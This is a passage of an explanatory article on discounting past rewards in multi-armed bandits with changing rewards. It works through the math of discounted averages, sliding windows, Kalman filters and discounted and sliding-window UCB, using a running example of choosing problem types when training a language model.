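# Discounting past rewards when the reward signal changes: bandits, reinforcement learning and AI training

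## Rewards that change while a system learns

Discounting past rewards is a way to learn from experience that goes out of date. Many learning systems choose among options by using past results to estimate how much reward each option brings. While the rewards stay the same, every past result is equally good evidence, and a plain average works well. Once the rewards change, older results describe conditions that no longer hold, and a system that still averages them in will keep making choices that used to be right. Discounting slightly reduces the weight of every past result each round, so recent results count for more. Researchers have worked out most of the theory in the multi-armed bandit problem, the simplest mathematical setting in which a learner must choose and learn at the same time. The method is also used in reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and reward) and in training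 language models.

### The bandit problem

*A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence, 2015) traces the name "multi-armed bandit" to "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A player faces several machines, called arms, each with its own unknown payoff. Each round, the player chooses one arm and sees only what that arm pays.

Take a program that trains a language model and has three kinds of problem in stock: algebra, coding and logic puzzles. In each round it picks one kind, gives the model a problem of that kind, and records 1 if the model solves it and 0 if not. Each kind of problem is an arm, and its mean reward is the model's success rate, say 0.5 for algebra, 0.35 for coding and 0.2 for logic. The program does not have these numbers. It has to estimate them by trying, and in this toy version its only aim is to collect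 as many solved problems as possible. (A real training program wants something subtler, which comes up below.)

Always picking the arm with the highest average so far doesn't work. If the first algebra problem fails and the first logic puzzle succeeds, algebra's average is 0, logic's can never fall back to 0, and the program never tries algebra again. So it has to play arms that look worse in some rounds, and the exploration problem is deciding how many. Regret is the expected reward from always playing the best arm minus the expected reward the learner collects. Each round on logic adds 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to the regret, and each round on coding adds 0.15.

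Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave what became the standard answer, UCB-1 (for "upper confidence bound"). The algorithm tries every arm once. From then on it computes an index for each arm and plays the arm with the highest:

index of arm j = x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the average reward from arm j, nⱼ is the number of times the learner has tried it, and n is the total number of rounds played. The second term is the confidence bonus, which is large for an arm with few tries and shrinks as the learner tries it more. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the program has tried algebra 800 times, coding 150 times and logic 50 times, and that the averages match the true rates. The indexes are 0.5 + 0.13 = 0.63 for algebra, 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 for coding and 0.2 + 0.53 = 0.73 for logic. The program picks a logic puzzle next, even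 though logic has the lowest average, because an average based on only 50 tries is the least certain of the three.

The size of the bonus comes from a standard inequality on averages. For a given number of tries, the chance that an arm's average falls short of its true mean by more than the bonus is at most n⁻⁴. Auer and colleagues used this to show that UCB-1 plays an arm whose mean is Δ below the best at most 8 ln n / Δ² times, plus a small constant. For logic over 10,000 rounds, that is about 820 tries. Regret therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, which Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 to be the best possible growth rate. These results assume that each arm's mean does not change.

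In a bandit, a choice does not affect the situation in the next round. Reinforcement learning mostly uses a richer model, the Markov decision process, in which the learner is always in some state and its action there determines the probabilities of the next reward and the next state. A bandit is a Markov decision process with a single state. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states, and a value estimate is the learner's running estimate of the total reward that will follow from a state.

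### What a lifetime average does after a change

Suppose the program has given the model 10,000 logic puzzles at a success rate of 0.2, which makes 2,000 solved. Then the model picks up a technique and its rate jumps to 0.8. After n more puzzles the lifetime average is, in expectation,

(2,000 + 0.8n) / (10,000 + n)

and this passes 0.5 only when n exceeds 10,000. The program needs as many rounds again as it has already played just to bring the estimate halfway to the truth. To reach 0.7 it needs 50,000. Had the jump come after 100 puzzles instead of 10,000, another 100 would have been enough to reach 0.5. The delay is proportional to the length of the history, so the systems that have learned longest are the slowest to correct themselves.

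The same arithmetic does more damage when rewards fall. Suppose the success rate for algebra is 0.8 for 10,000 rounds and then drops to 0.2, while the rate for coding stays at 0.5. A program that chooses only by average reward will keep choosing algebra for about 10,000 more rounds, solving 0.3 fewer problems per round on average than it would with coding, or about 3,000 fewer in total.

UCB-1's bonus offers little protection, because it depends only on counts. It allows for variance, the random error in an average of limited observations. The drop in algebra creates bias, a systematic error from observations made before the change, which the counts don't reflect. Right after the drop, the bonus for algebra is about 0.04, while the estimate is off by 0.6.

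An arm that improves while the learner is neglecting it poses a different problem. UCB-1 rarely returns to an arm that trails by 0.3. Setting the indexes of the two arms equal gives a wait between tries of about 290 rounds at round 10,000 and about 39,000 rounds at round one million. If the arm becomes the best one just after a try, the program cannot find out until the next. Less noisy rewards would not remove this problem. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) separates the reward lost in estimating an arm, which falls when the arm's rewards vary less, from the reward lost in monitoring arms that may improve unobserved, which remains.

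### Measuring the change and its cost

Ordinary regret is a poor measure when rewards change, because it compares a program only with the best single arm. Suppose algebra problems are solved at a rate of 0.8 for 10,000 rounds and 0.2 for the next 10,000, while logic problems have the opposite rates. Playing either arm throughout yields 10,000 solved problems, so a program that always chooses algebra has zero ordinary regret. Switching from algebra to logic when the rates change would yield 16,000. Dynamic regret compares the program with the best arm in each round, which gives it a regret of 6,000. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) point out that the gap between the two measures can grow in direct proportion to the number of rounds.

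By this measure, UCB-1 can do badly when rewards change, because it rarely tries arms that have performed poorly and so can be slow to detect that one of them has become the best. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that any policy with logarithmic regret under fixed rewards, such as UCB-1, must have regret of at least order T / log T over T rounds when rewards can change abruptly. That is nearly a constant loss per round.

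How much any learner must lose depends on how much the rewards change, which the literature measures in two main ways. Garivier and Moulines assume that the reward distributions stay fixed except at unknown rounds, called breakpoints, when they jump. They write Υ for the number of breakpoints up to round T. The algebra–logic swap has Υ = 1 because both arms jump at the same round.

Besbes and colleagues instead limit the total distance that the means travel. For each round, take the largest move by any arm's mean, then add these up:

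Σₜ maxₖ |μₜ₊₁(k) − μₜ(k)| ≤ V

where μₜ(k) is the mean reward of arm k at round t, and V is the variation budget. The swap uses up 0.6 of the budget. If logic instead climbs evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 over 10,000 rounds, the variation is again 0.6, but every one of those rounds is now a breakpoint and Υ says almost nothing useful. Breakpoints fit rare, large jumps; the budget fits slow drift, and it can also describe jumps.

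The budget V puts a lower limit on the dynamic regret of any algorithm. An opponent can cut the T rounds into batches of length L. In each batch one arm, drawn afresh at random, has mean 1/2 + ε, and all the others have mean 1/2. If ε is about 1/√L, then L observations are too few to identify the good arm reliably, so any learner loses on the order of ε per round, or T/√L in total. Shorter batches increase this loss, but they also use more variation, roughly ε per batch or T/L^(3/2) in all, which has to stay within V. The shortest batch that the budget allows is therefore L = (T/V)^(2/3), and putting this into T/√L gives a regret of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3). With K arms the full result is (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

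Besbes and colleagues put the worst-case regret under fixed rewards at order √T. Over a million rounds, with V = 1 and constants left out, that is 1,000, compared with 10,000 when rewards change. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the worst-case regret, whatever the method. If V grows more slowly, the limit is attainable up to small factors. Wei and Srivastava (2021) showed in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that versions of UCB with periodic restarts, a sliding window or a discount factor all achieve regret of the right order.

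### Where the change comes from in AI training

The most basic reason rewards drift in AI training is that the model improves. A model that solves a fifth of its logic puzzles this week may solve most of them next week. Practice on algebra may also raise its score on logic, so an arm's expected reward can change even when the algorithm isn't choosing that arm. In *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a real version of the running example, with problem categories as arms, and treated it as a bandit with changing rewards for this reason.

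Their program bases an arm's reward on the average absolute "advantage" of the model's attempts rather than on success itself. An attempt's absolute advantage is the distance between its score and the mean score on the same problem, measured in standard deviations. When attempts either pass or fail, with success rate p, the average is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is highest at p = 0.5. This makes the reward drift in a less obvious way than in the toy version. As the model's success rate on logic problems climbs from 0.2 to 0.8, the arm's reward rises from 0.8 to 1 and then falls back to 0.8. A learner could underestimate the arm's reward and later overestimate it in the same run, even though the model improved throughout.

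Rewards can also change for reasons outside the model. In training from human feedback, the score often comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. When developers retrain it, the same answer can get a different score, and the rewards of all the arms may jump at once. User preferences also shift, usually more gradually. Garivier and Moulines give the example of a news website whose visitors' interests change over time. If a service learns which of several models to send a question to, its records go out of date whenever a provider updates one of those models under the same name. A single system may well face both abrupt and gradual changes. Retraining and updates look like breakpoints, while a model's own improvement and its users' changing tastes are closer to slow use of the variation budget.

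### Two discounts with one symbol

Anyone who knows some reinforcement learning will have met a discount factor already, and it is a different one. In a Markov decision process the learner usually maximizes a sum of future rewards,

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This is the future discount. The discount factor for past observations, which authors also write γ, multiplies the weight of each old observation once per round, so that a reward seen at round s has weight γ^(t−s) at round t. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 rounds further in the future counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one under the future discount, and an observation 100 rounds old counts for about 0.37 of a new one under the other. The formulas mirror each other but the purposes don't. The future discount is part of the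 goal, since it sets how much later rewards are worth. The discount factor on past observations belongs to the estimation and sets how quickly evidence goes stale. A system can use both, with unrelated values, and a harm that arrives late can lose weight under each.

Garivier and Moulines credit the use of a discount factor in UCB to 2006 work by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári. In a set of slides titled *Discounted UCB*, Kocsis and Szepesvári replaced the plain sums and counts in a refined version of UCB-1 with discounted ones. They tested values of γ from 0.99 to 0.99999, as well as no discounting. In *Multi-armed Bandit, Dynamic Environments and Meta-Bandits*, Hartland, Gelly and colleagues (2006) ran much the same pair of algorithms on six simulated website visitors, for a million steps each. Total regret was about 230,000 without discounting and about 60,000 with it. But for the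 one visitor whose preferences never changed, regret was about 400 without discounting and about 7,300 with it.

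## The discounted average and the sliding window

In the simulation by Hartland and colleagues, discounting helped when preferences changed and hurt when they didn't. Both effects come from how a weighted average divides its weight between new and old observations. They are easiest to see with a single arm that gives a reward every round. Xₜ is the reward in round t, μₜ is the arm's mean reward in that round, and σ² is the variance of each Xₜ.

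### Definitions

The discounted average gives the newest reward a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on back to the first round. It then divides by the total weight:

(Xₜ + γXₜ₋₁ + γ²Xₜ₋₂ + … + γ^(t−1)X₁) / (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(t−1))

The denominator equals (1 − γ^t)/(1 − γ), which rises toward the memory length, 1/(1 − γ), as t grows. At γ = 1 the denominator is t, and the formula gives the lifetime average. At γ = 0 only the latest reward counts. Statisticians call this an exponentially weighted moving average. Luxenberg and Boyd (2024), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models*, trace the weights to Poisson in the nineteenth century and the statistical method to Brown, who used it in 1956 to forecast demand. The weights can also be justified in terms of likelihood. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential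 family*, apply them to the log-likelihood of each observation and find the parameter that maximizes the sum. For pass-or-fail rewards with no other information, that parameter is the discounted share of passes.

A program doesn't have to keep the old rewards to compute any of this. It stores a discounted sum and a discounted count. Each round it multiplies both by γ, adds the new reward to the sum and 1 to the count, and divides. Once the count has settled at 1/(1 − γ), the update simplifies to

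new estimate = old estimate + (1 − γ) × (new reward − old estimate)

At γ = 0.99, each reward moves the estimate 1% of the way toward that reward. A lifetime average uses the same update, except that its step is 1/n, which shrinks with each reward, instead of the constant 1 − γ.

If a program using the short form sets the first estimate to 0 and applies the constant step from round one, that 0 still has 61% of the weight after 50 rounds at γ = 0.99. Dividing by the actual discounted count avoids this. The step in round t is then (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^t), which for the same γ is 1 in the first round, about 0.50 in the second and about 0.10 in the tenth. The estimate therefore starts as an ordinary average and gradually becomes a discounted one.

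The sliding window is the plain average of the last τ rewards, so each reward has weight 1/τ for τ rounds and weight 0 after that. To update the average, a program adds the newest reward divided by τ and subtracts the reward from τ rounds ago, also divided by τ.

With several arms, the weights can age in every round or only in rounds when the learner chooses that arm. Garivier and Moulines age them in every round, but each arm's sums include only the rounds in which the learner chose it. While the learner chooses other arms, an arm's discounted sum and count shrink by the same factor, so its estimate stays the same but its next reward has more weight. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, if an arm has a count of 100 and the learner doesn't choose it for 100 rounds, its next reward moves the estimate by about 2.7% of the gap between the reward and the estimate, instead of 1%. With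 a sliding window of τ rounds, an arm that the learner hasn't chosen for τ rounds has no estimate.

Other programs apply the constant step only when they try the arm, so a new reward gets the same weight whether the estimate is old or recent. *NCCL-BOT* (Shteingart, Sapio and colleagues, 2026) describes such an estimator for a bandit that chooses how GPUs exchange data. The paper uses a step of 0.1, equivalent to γ = 0.9 per try, and recommends it for long-running programs.

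### How many observations a discounted average is worth

For independent rewards, the variance of a weighted average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Once the count has settled, the weights are (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on, so the variance is

σ²(1 − γ)² × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²(1 − γ)² / (1 − γ²) = σ²(1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

A plain average of n rewards has variance σ²/n. The discounted average therefore has the same variance as a plain average of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) rewards, which is 199 at γ = 0.99. This number is easy to confuse with the memory length, which is 100 at the same γ.

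The memory length is the total weight on all rewards, counted in units of the newest reward's weight, and it determines how far one new reward can move the estimate. Here the total is 100, but it is spread over far more than 100 rewards, and those more than 100 rounds old hold 37% of it. Noise depends on how widely the weight is spread, so the discounted average cancels more noise than a sliding window that puts the same total on only 100 rewards. The discounted average has half the window's variance, though both respond about equally strongly to the next reward.

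*When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) uses the same factor to convert averaging over time into an equivalent batch size. Muon, an optimizer for training neural networks, keeps a discounted average of gradients, each computed on a small batch of examples. With batches of 4 and γ of about 0.951, this average has the same variance as the gradient from a single batch of 160, because (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) is 40.

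The price of a long memory is the age of the data. If the newest reward has age 0, the mean age under discounting is

(1 − γ) × (0 + 1γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = γ/(1 − γ)

or 99 rounds at γ = 0.99. In a window of τ rounds the mean age is (τ − 1)/2. For a window of 199 that is also 99, and this is no accident. Putting τ = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) into (τ − 1)/2 gives γ/(1 − γ) for every γ, so a window with the same variance as a discounted average always has the same mean age.

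### Noise against lag under steady drift

Now let the mean reward rise by a constant d per round. A reward of age k came from a mean that was lower by dk, so the discounted average falls short of the current mean by d times the mean age of its data, dγ/(1 − γ). Adding the square of this bias to the variance gives the mean squared error:

σ²(1 − γ)/(1 + γ) + d²γ²/(1 − γ)²

When γ is close to 1, this is roughly σ²(1 − γ)/2 + d²/(1 − γ)². Raising γ shrinks the noise term and inflates the lag term. Wei and Srivastava call this choice "remembering-versus-forgetting", in parallel with exploration versus exploitation. Setting the derivative with respect to 1 − γ to zero gives σ²/2 = 2d²/(1 − γ)³, so the error is smallest near

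1 − γ = (4d²/σ²)^(1/3)

The appendix to *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* shows that the exact formula also has a single minimum. The minimum approaches this value as the drift gets small.

In the logic puzzle example, if the model's success rate climbs by 0.001 per round, it goes from 0.2 to 0.8 in 600 rounds. A pass-or-fail reward has variance 0.25 when the success rate is 0.5, and not much less over the rest of that range. With σ² = 0.25 and d = 0.001, the formula gives 1 − γ = 0.025, so γ is about 0.975 and the memory length is about 40 rounds.

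| γ | Memory length | Noise (standard deviation) | Lag (bias) | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.115 | 0.009 | 0.115 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.082 |
| 0.975 | 40 | 0.056 | 0.039 | 0.068 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.035 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 0.025 | 0.199 | 0.201 |

Even the best choice of γ leaves a typical error of about 0.07, which is large if the arms differ by 0.1. Only slower drift or less noisy rewards would reduce the error further.

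Near the best setting, two-thirds of the mean squared error is noise and one-third is lag. The noise part is inversely proportional to the memory length and the lag part grows with its square, so a memory c times the ideal length multiplies the error by 2/(3c) + c²/3. Halving the ideal length raises the error by 42% and doubling it raises the error by 67%, both of which are tolerable. The gap widens with larger mistakes: a memory four times too short multiplies the error by 2.7, and one four times too long multiplies it by 5.5. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) finds the same asymmetry in a regression problem with drifting data. Someone who can only guess at the drift should therefore favor a shorter memory, at least when the goal is to minimize squared error.

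The best memory length changes more slowly than the drift does. If success on another kind of problem climbs a tenth as fast, the formula gives a memory of about 184 rounds, only 4.6 times as long. A learner that applies one γ to both arms has to compromise. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* proves that when the directions of a gradient differ in their ratio of squared drift to noise, one shared constant has a strictly larger total error than constants chosen separately for each direction, and the same arithmetic applies to arms.

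The tradeoff doesn't depend on steady drift in one direction. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) tracks how common a class of examples is when that frequency can move up or down by at most δ per round. Its error bound has a noise term proportional to the square root of the step size and a lag term equal to δ divided by the step size. Balancing the two again makes the best step size proportional to δ to the power 2/3.

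The sliding window's mean squared error is σ²/τ + d²(τ − 1)²/4, or roughly σ²/τ + d²τ²/4, which is smallest near τ = (2σ²/d²)^(1/3). With the numbers above, that is 79 rounds, about twice the discounted average's memory length, and the error is again about 0.068. To leading order, the two methods have the same minimum error for any drift and noise, because a window with the same variance as a discounted average also has the same mean age, and under steady drift the error depends only on those two quantities. These settings minimize estimation error, but the γ that minimizes a bandit's regret can be quite different.

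### After a jump

The difference in shape is easy to see after a sudden change. Suppose the success rate on logic puzzles has long been 0.2 and jumps to 0.8, and the program sees one logic result per round. After n rounds at the new rate, the old rewards still have γ^n of the weight in the discounted average, so the estimate is too low by 0.6γ^n on average. Their share of the weight in the sliding window is 1 − n/τ, which reaches zero after τ rounds. The shortfalls for γ = 0.99 and the equal-variance window of 199 rounds are as follows.

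| Rounds since the jump | Discounted average | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 150 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 199 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0 |

The discounted average is closer to the new rate for the first 158 rounds after the jump. It gives the newest rewards the largest weights, so it moves quickly at first, while the window replaces one old reward per round and moves at a constant pace. After that the window is closer, and its bias reaches zero once it has dropped all the old rewards, while the discounted average keeps a shrinking bias toward the old rate. Summed over all the rounds after the jump, the bias is the same for both, 0.6 times the mean age of 99, or 59.4. The sum of the squared bias is about a third larger for the window, because more of its bias falls in the early rounds, when the error is large.

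How quickly a learner responds to the change depends on how close the rival arm's reward is to the logic arm's new value. If the rival's reward is 0.5, the logic estimate has to get halfway to its new value, which takes 69 rounds with discounting and 100 with the window. The lifetime average took 10,000 rounds after a history of the same length. If the rival's reward is 0.75, the estimate has to come within 0.05 of the true value, which takes 248 rounds with discounting and 183 with the window. These figures leave out noise and hold only if the program keeps trying the logic arm. Neither method corrects the estimate for an arm that the program has stopped trying.

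### The random walk and the Kalman filter

A random walk falls between steady drift and a single jump. The mean takes a small random step up or down every round, and for this kind of change the discounted average is the best linear estimate.

The result comes from economics. In 1956 Milton Friedman assumed that people forecast their income with an exponentially weighted average of past income, which he thought plausible but justified only informally. In 1960 John Muth looked for the kind of income that would make this rule optimal and found that it was a hidden random walk observed through independent noise. The rule then gives the best linear forecast at every horizon, because the only predictable part of future income is the current level of the walk. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* rederives Muth's result with modern tools.

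The modern tool is the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. It keeps an estimate together with the variance of its error. Let q be the variance of the walk's step in each round, and let P be the error variance just before a new reward arrives. The filter works in three steps:

1. It computes the gain, K = P/(P + σ²), which is the share of the total uncertainty that comes from the estimate rather than from the new reward.
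2. It moves the estimate by K times the gap between the new reward and the old estimate, which lowers the error variance to (1 − K)P.
3. It adds q to the error variance, because the mean may move before the next reward.

After enough rounds, the variance that step 2 removes equals the variance that step 3 adds, so KP = q and the gain stops changing. From then on the update is that of a discounted average with 1 − γ = K. Combining KP = q with the definition of K gives K²/(1 − K) = q/σ², and solving for K gives

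K = (√(ρ² + 4ρ) − ρ)/2, where ρ = q/σ²

In QuantEcon's example, the walk's steps have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, so ρ = 0.04 and K = 0.181. Each past observation's weight is therefore multiplied by 0.819 every round. In the logic-puzzle example, with σ² = 0.25 and steps of standard deviation 0.01, the gain is 0.0198 and the memory length is about 50 rounds. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) states the same equivalence for estimates of how often events occur, where a gain K per observation corresponds to exponential decay with a time constant of −1/ln(1 − K) observations.

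When ρ is small, K is close to √(q/σ²). The square root replaces the cube root of the steady-drift formula because a random walk partly cancels itself, so the lag grows more slowly as the memory lengthens. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* traces the square-root law to 1976 work on adaptive filters by Widrow and colleagues. The window now does worse than discounting. Under discounting, the lag contributes about q/(2(1 − γ)) to the mean squared error, and the lowest total error is σ√q. A window's lag contributes about qτ/3, so its lowest total is 2σ√(q/3), which is 15% larger.

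The discounted average is optimal if two conditions hold. The gain must have settled, which takes a while after the start, and the mean must follow a random walk whose q and σ² the designer knows. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so they can follow a random walk only for a limited time. A long enough record of rewards contains information about both q and σ². Pollock's *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)* shows that the round-to-round changes in such a series form a first-order moving average, meaning that each change is correlated only with its immediate neighbors. The strength of that correlation depends on ρ, so measuring it is one way to learn γ from data.

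### Storage

The discounted average stores two numbers per arm, or six for three kinds of problem, however close γ is to 1. A sliding window has to store the last τ rewards and the arm each came from, because the program subtracts each reward when it expires. The extra storage is negligible at τ = 199, but it starts to matter with a window of a million rounds and thousands of separate learners.

Wei and Srivastava also analyze a third option, restarting an ordinary average every τ rounds. This needs as little storage as discounting and excludes older rewards as strictly as a window. But just after a restart the learner knows nothing about any arm, and they point out that regret builds up quickly then.

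Discounting loses its storage advantage for some quantities other than the mean. Luxenberg and Boyd show that a short exact update exists when the fitting criterion is quadratic, as it is for averages and least-squares regression. For a discounted median, a program generally has to store the entire history and solve a problem that grows every round, whereas a window's problem stays the same size. Their method for such cases keeps a window of recent data exactly and summarizes everything older in a quadratic approximation.

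### When nothing changes

If the mean never moves, neither estimator is biased once the starting value no longer affects it, but the noise in both never goes away. At γ = 0.99, or in a window of 199 rounds, the standard deviation of an estimated success rate near 0.5 is 0.035 after a thousand rounds and still 0.035 after a million. The lifetime average's standard deviation falls to 0.005 after 10,000 rounds and 0.0005 after a million. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) points out that estimates made with a forgetting factor in vehicle control converge to the true values in a stationary environment only if the factor is exactly 1. The Kalman filter can handle a mean that never moves if the designer sets q to zero. Its gain then keeps falling, and as *FILT3R* (2026) notes in a system for reconstructing 3D scenes from video, it averages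 over an ever longer history.

A learner choosing between arms keeps making mistakes if the noise in its estimates never goes away. Suppose two arms have fixed success rates of 0.50 and 0.45, and the learner sees a result from both in every round. With γ = 0.99, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.05, as large as the true difference, so the estimates rank the arms wrongly in about 16% of rounds, however long the learner runs. With lifetime averages, that share falls toward zero.

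The disadvantage of a constant step may not show over a short run. Shteingart and colleagues replayed recorded data transfers for 100 steps each, with timings that mostly settled after the first ten or so. Their bandit lost 1.21% of transfer time relative to the best method with a constant step of 0.1, and 1.23% with its usual estimator, a difference well within noise. A lifetime average has little time to pull ahead in 100 steps, and they recommend the constant step because of drift, not because of this result.

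Noise also affects the two estimators differently. A single surprising reward can move the discounted average by up to 0.01 at γ = 0.99, and the effect then fades gradually. In the window of 199, the same reward moves the estimate by only half as much, but it does so once when it enters and again, in the opposite direction, when it drops out. A chance run of twenty failed puzzles therefore lowers the estimate and, 199 rounds later, raises it again over twenty rounds. During that rise the arm seems to be improving, although the model has not changed and the latest results are ordinary.

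## Bandit algorithms that discount past rewards

A discounted average tracks an arm's changing rewards only while the learner keeps trying that arm. The confidence bonus determines when a neglected arm is tried again, so a bandit algorithm for changing rewards has to discount past observations in the bonus as well as in the reward estimate. Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed discounted UCB, which uses the same discounted counts for both. Garivier and Moulines introduced sliding-window UCB and bounded the regret of both algorithms.

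### Discounted UCB

For each arm j, the algorithm stores a discounted sum of rewards Sⱼ and a discounted count of tries Nⱼ. As in the previous section, it multiplies every sum and count by γ each round and adds an observation only for the arm it played. It tries every arm once, then always plays the arm with the highest index.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the index is

index of arm j = Sⱼ/Nⱼ + 2√(ξ ln n / Nⱼ)

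where n is the total of all the discounted counts, which settles at the memory length, and ξ is a constant that controls how much the algorithm explores. The proofs need ξ to be above 1/2. Garivier and Moulines use exactly 1/2 in their simulations, which turns the bonus into √(2 ln n / Nⱼ). That is the UCB-1 formula with discounted counts in place of plain ones.

While the program doesn't play an arm, the estimate Sⱼ/Nⱼ stays the same, but the bonus grows because Nⱼ, which is in its denominator, shrinks. At γ = 0.999, the bonus of an unplayed arm doubles in about 1,390 rounds. Under UCB-1 it grows very slowly, with the square root of ln n.

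In the running example, the success rates are 0.5 for algebra, 0.35 for coding and 0.2 for logic. Since the algorithm always plays the arm with the highest index, the three indexes stay close to equal in the long run. With γ = 0.999, the discounted counts that make them equal are about 758 for algebra, 170 for coding and 73 for logic, so the algorithm plays them in roughly 76%, 17% and 7% of rounds. It returns to logic about every 14 rounds, whether it has played 10,000 rounds or a million, while the gaps between logic rounds keep growing under UCB-1.

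UCB-1 would have about the same counts after its first 1,000 rounds, but discounted UCB with a memory length of 1,000 keeps exploring at that early rate forever. This exploration loses about 470 solved problems in every 10,000 rounds, even if the success rates never change, but it lets the program detect improvements. If logic's success rate jumps to 0.8, the program will probably try a logic puzzle within a few rounds, and each success raises logic's index and leads to another try. Because logic's count is only 73, about 73 tries at the new rate bring its estimate up to 0.5.

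With a short memory, the algorithm loses a lot of reward to exploration. At γ = 0.99 the same calculation gives a split of 53%, 29% and 18%, which is not far from choosing at random. Even algebra, the arm with the most data, has a bonus of about 0.42, which is larger than any difference between the three success rates. So γ = 0.99, which gave a reasonable estimate of a single arm in the previous section, works poorly for choosing among three.

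### Sliding-window UCB

Sliding-window UCB computes each arm's average and count from the last τ rounds only. Once the window is full, the index is

index of arm j = (average reward of arm j in the window) + √(ξ ln τ / Nⱼ)

where Nⱼ is now the number of times the learner played arm j in those τ rounds. When an old try drops out of the window, the arm's count falls by one and its bonus rises. If the last try drops out, the bonus is infinite, so the algorithm plays the arm next.

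When τ equals the memory length, this bonus is half the size of the discounted one for the same ξ and counts. Garivier and Moulines double the bonus in discounted UCB because old rewards never lose all their weight. Half of the doubled bonus allows for bias from rewards before the last breakpoint, and the other half for noise. A window has no such bias once τ rounds have passed since the breakpoint. With τ = 1,000 and ξ = 1/2, the running example settles at about 90% algebra, 8% coding and 3% logic, and exploration lowers the reward by about 0.019 per round. Most of the difference from the discounted version comes from the smaller bonus, so it isn't evidence that a window gives better estimates.

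### Where the regret comes from

The proof bounds how many times the algorithm plays each arm while that arm is not the best. Regret is at most the sum of these counts over all arms, since rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Right after a breakpoint the estimates may be badly wrong, so Garivier and Moulines treat every round for a stretch afterward as a mistake. For a window, the stretch is τ rounds. For discounting, it lasts until the remaining weight of the old rewards is small compared with the bonus, which takes roughly the memory length times its logarithm. At γ = 0.999, that is about 7,000 rounds, or seven memory lengths.

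Outside these stretches, the algorithm can play a worse arm only if it overestimates that arm, underestimates the best one, or has so little data on the worse arm that the bonus exceeds half the gap between them. Large estimation errors are rare. The number of tries it takes to make the bonus small enough is

16 ξ ln n / Δ²

where Δ is the smallest gap by which the arm ever trails the best one. Under fixed rewards, UCB-1 pays roughly this kind of cost once, with the logarithm growing slowly. Under discounting the count keeps draining away, so the learner has to pay it again in every memory length, and there are T(1 − γ) memory lengths in T rounds.

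The usual inequalities for averages don't apply directly here, because the number of tries depends on the rewards that the learner has already seen. Garivier and Moulines prove a new inequality for discounted sums to deal with this. With constants left out, the result for discounted UCB is

wrong plays ≲ T(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)) / Δ² + Υ ln(1/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ)

As γ approaches 1, the repeated exploration shrinks and the loss after breakpoints grows. Ignoring constants, the two are equal when 1 − γ = √(Υ/T). Garivier and Moulines choose γ = 1 − ¼√(Υ/T) for rewards between 0 and 1, which gives a regret of order √(ΥT) · log T.

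For the sliding window, the corresponding sum is T ln τ / (Δ²τ) + Υτ, plus a small term. The loss after a breakpoint has no logarithm because old data drop out of the window completely. Setting τ = 2√(T ln T / Υ) gives a regret bound of order √(ΥT log T). This is smaller than the bound for discounting by a factor of √(log T), which is about 3.7 at a million rounds, though actual regret may not differ by that much.

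With a million rounds and four breakpoints, these formulas give a memory length of 2,000 rounds and a window of about 3,700 rounds. With 400 breakpoints, the memory length would be 200 rounds. Memory length is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of breakpoints, Υ, so a hundredfold error in Υ leads to only a tenfold error in memory length.

If breakpoints arrive at a constant rate r per round, regret in this analysis grows in proportion to time whatever the value of γ. The best γ is 1 − √r/4, regardless of the length of the run. With one breakpoint per 10,000 rounds, this gives a memory of 400 rounds.

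The constants in the bound on discounted UCB are large. In Garivier and Moulines's three-arm simulation, described below, one arm trails the best by 0.1. For that arm, the bound's leading term is more than 300,000 wrong plays in a run of 10,000 rounds. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at that length, and is useful instead for how it grows with T and Υ.

### Why every learner must retry bad arms

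Garivier and Moulines show that a cleverer algorithm can't avoid the repeated exploration, by comparing two versions of the same game. In one version, the rewards never change, and one arm is always worse than the best. In the other, that arm becomes the best for a single, randomly placed block of rounds, then returns to its original rewards.

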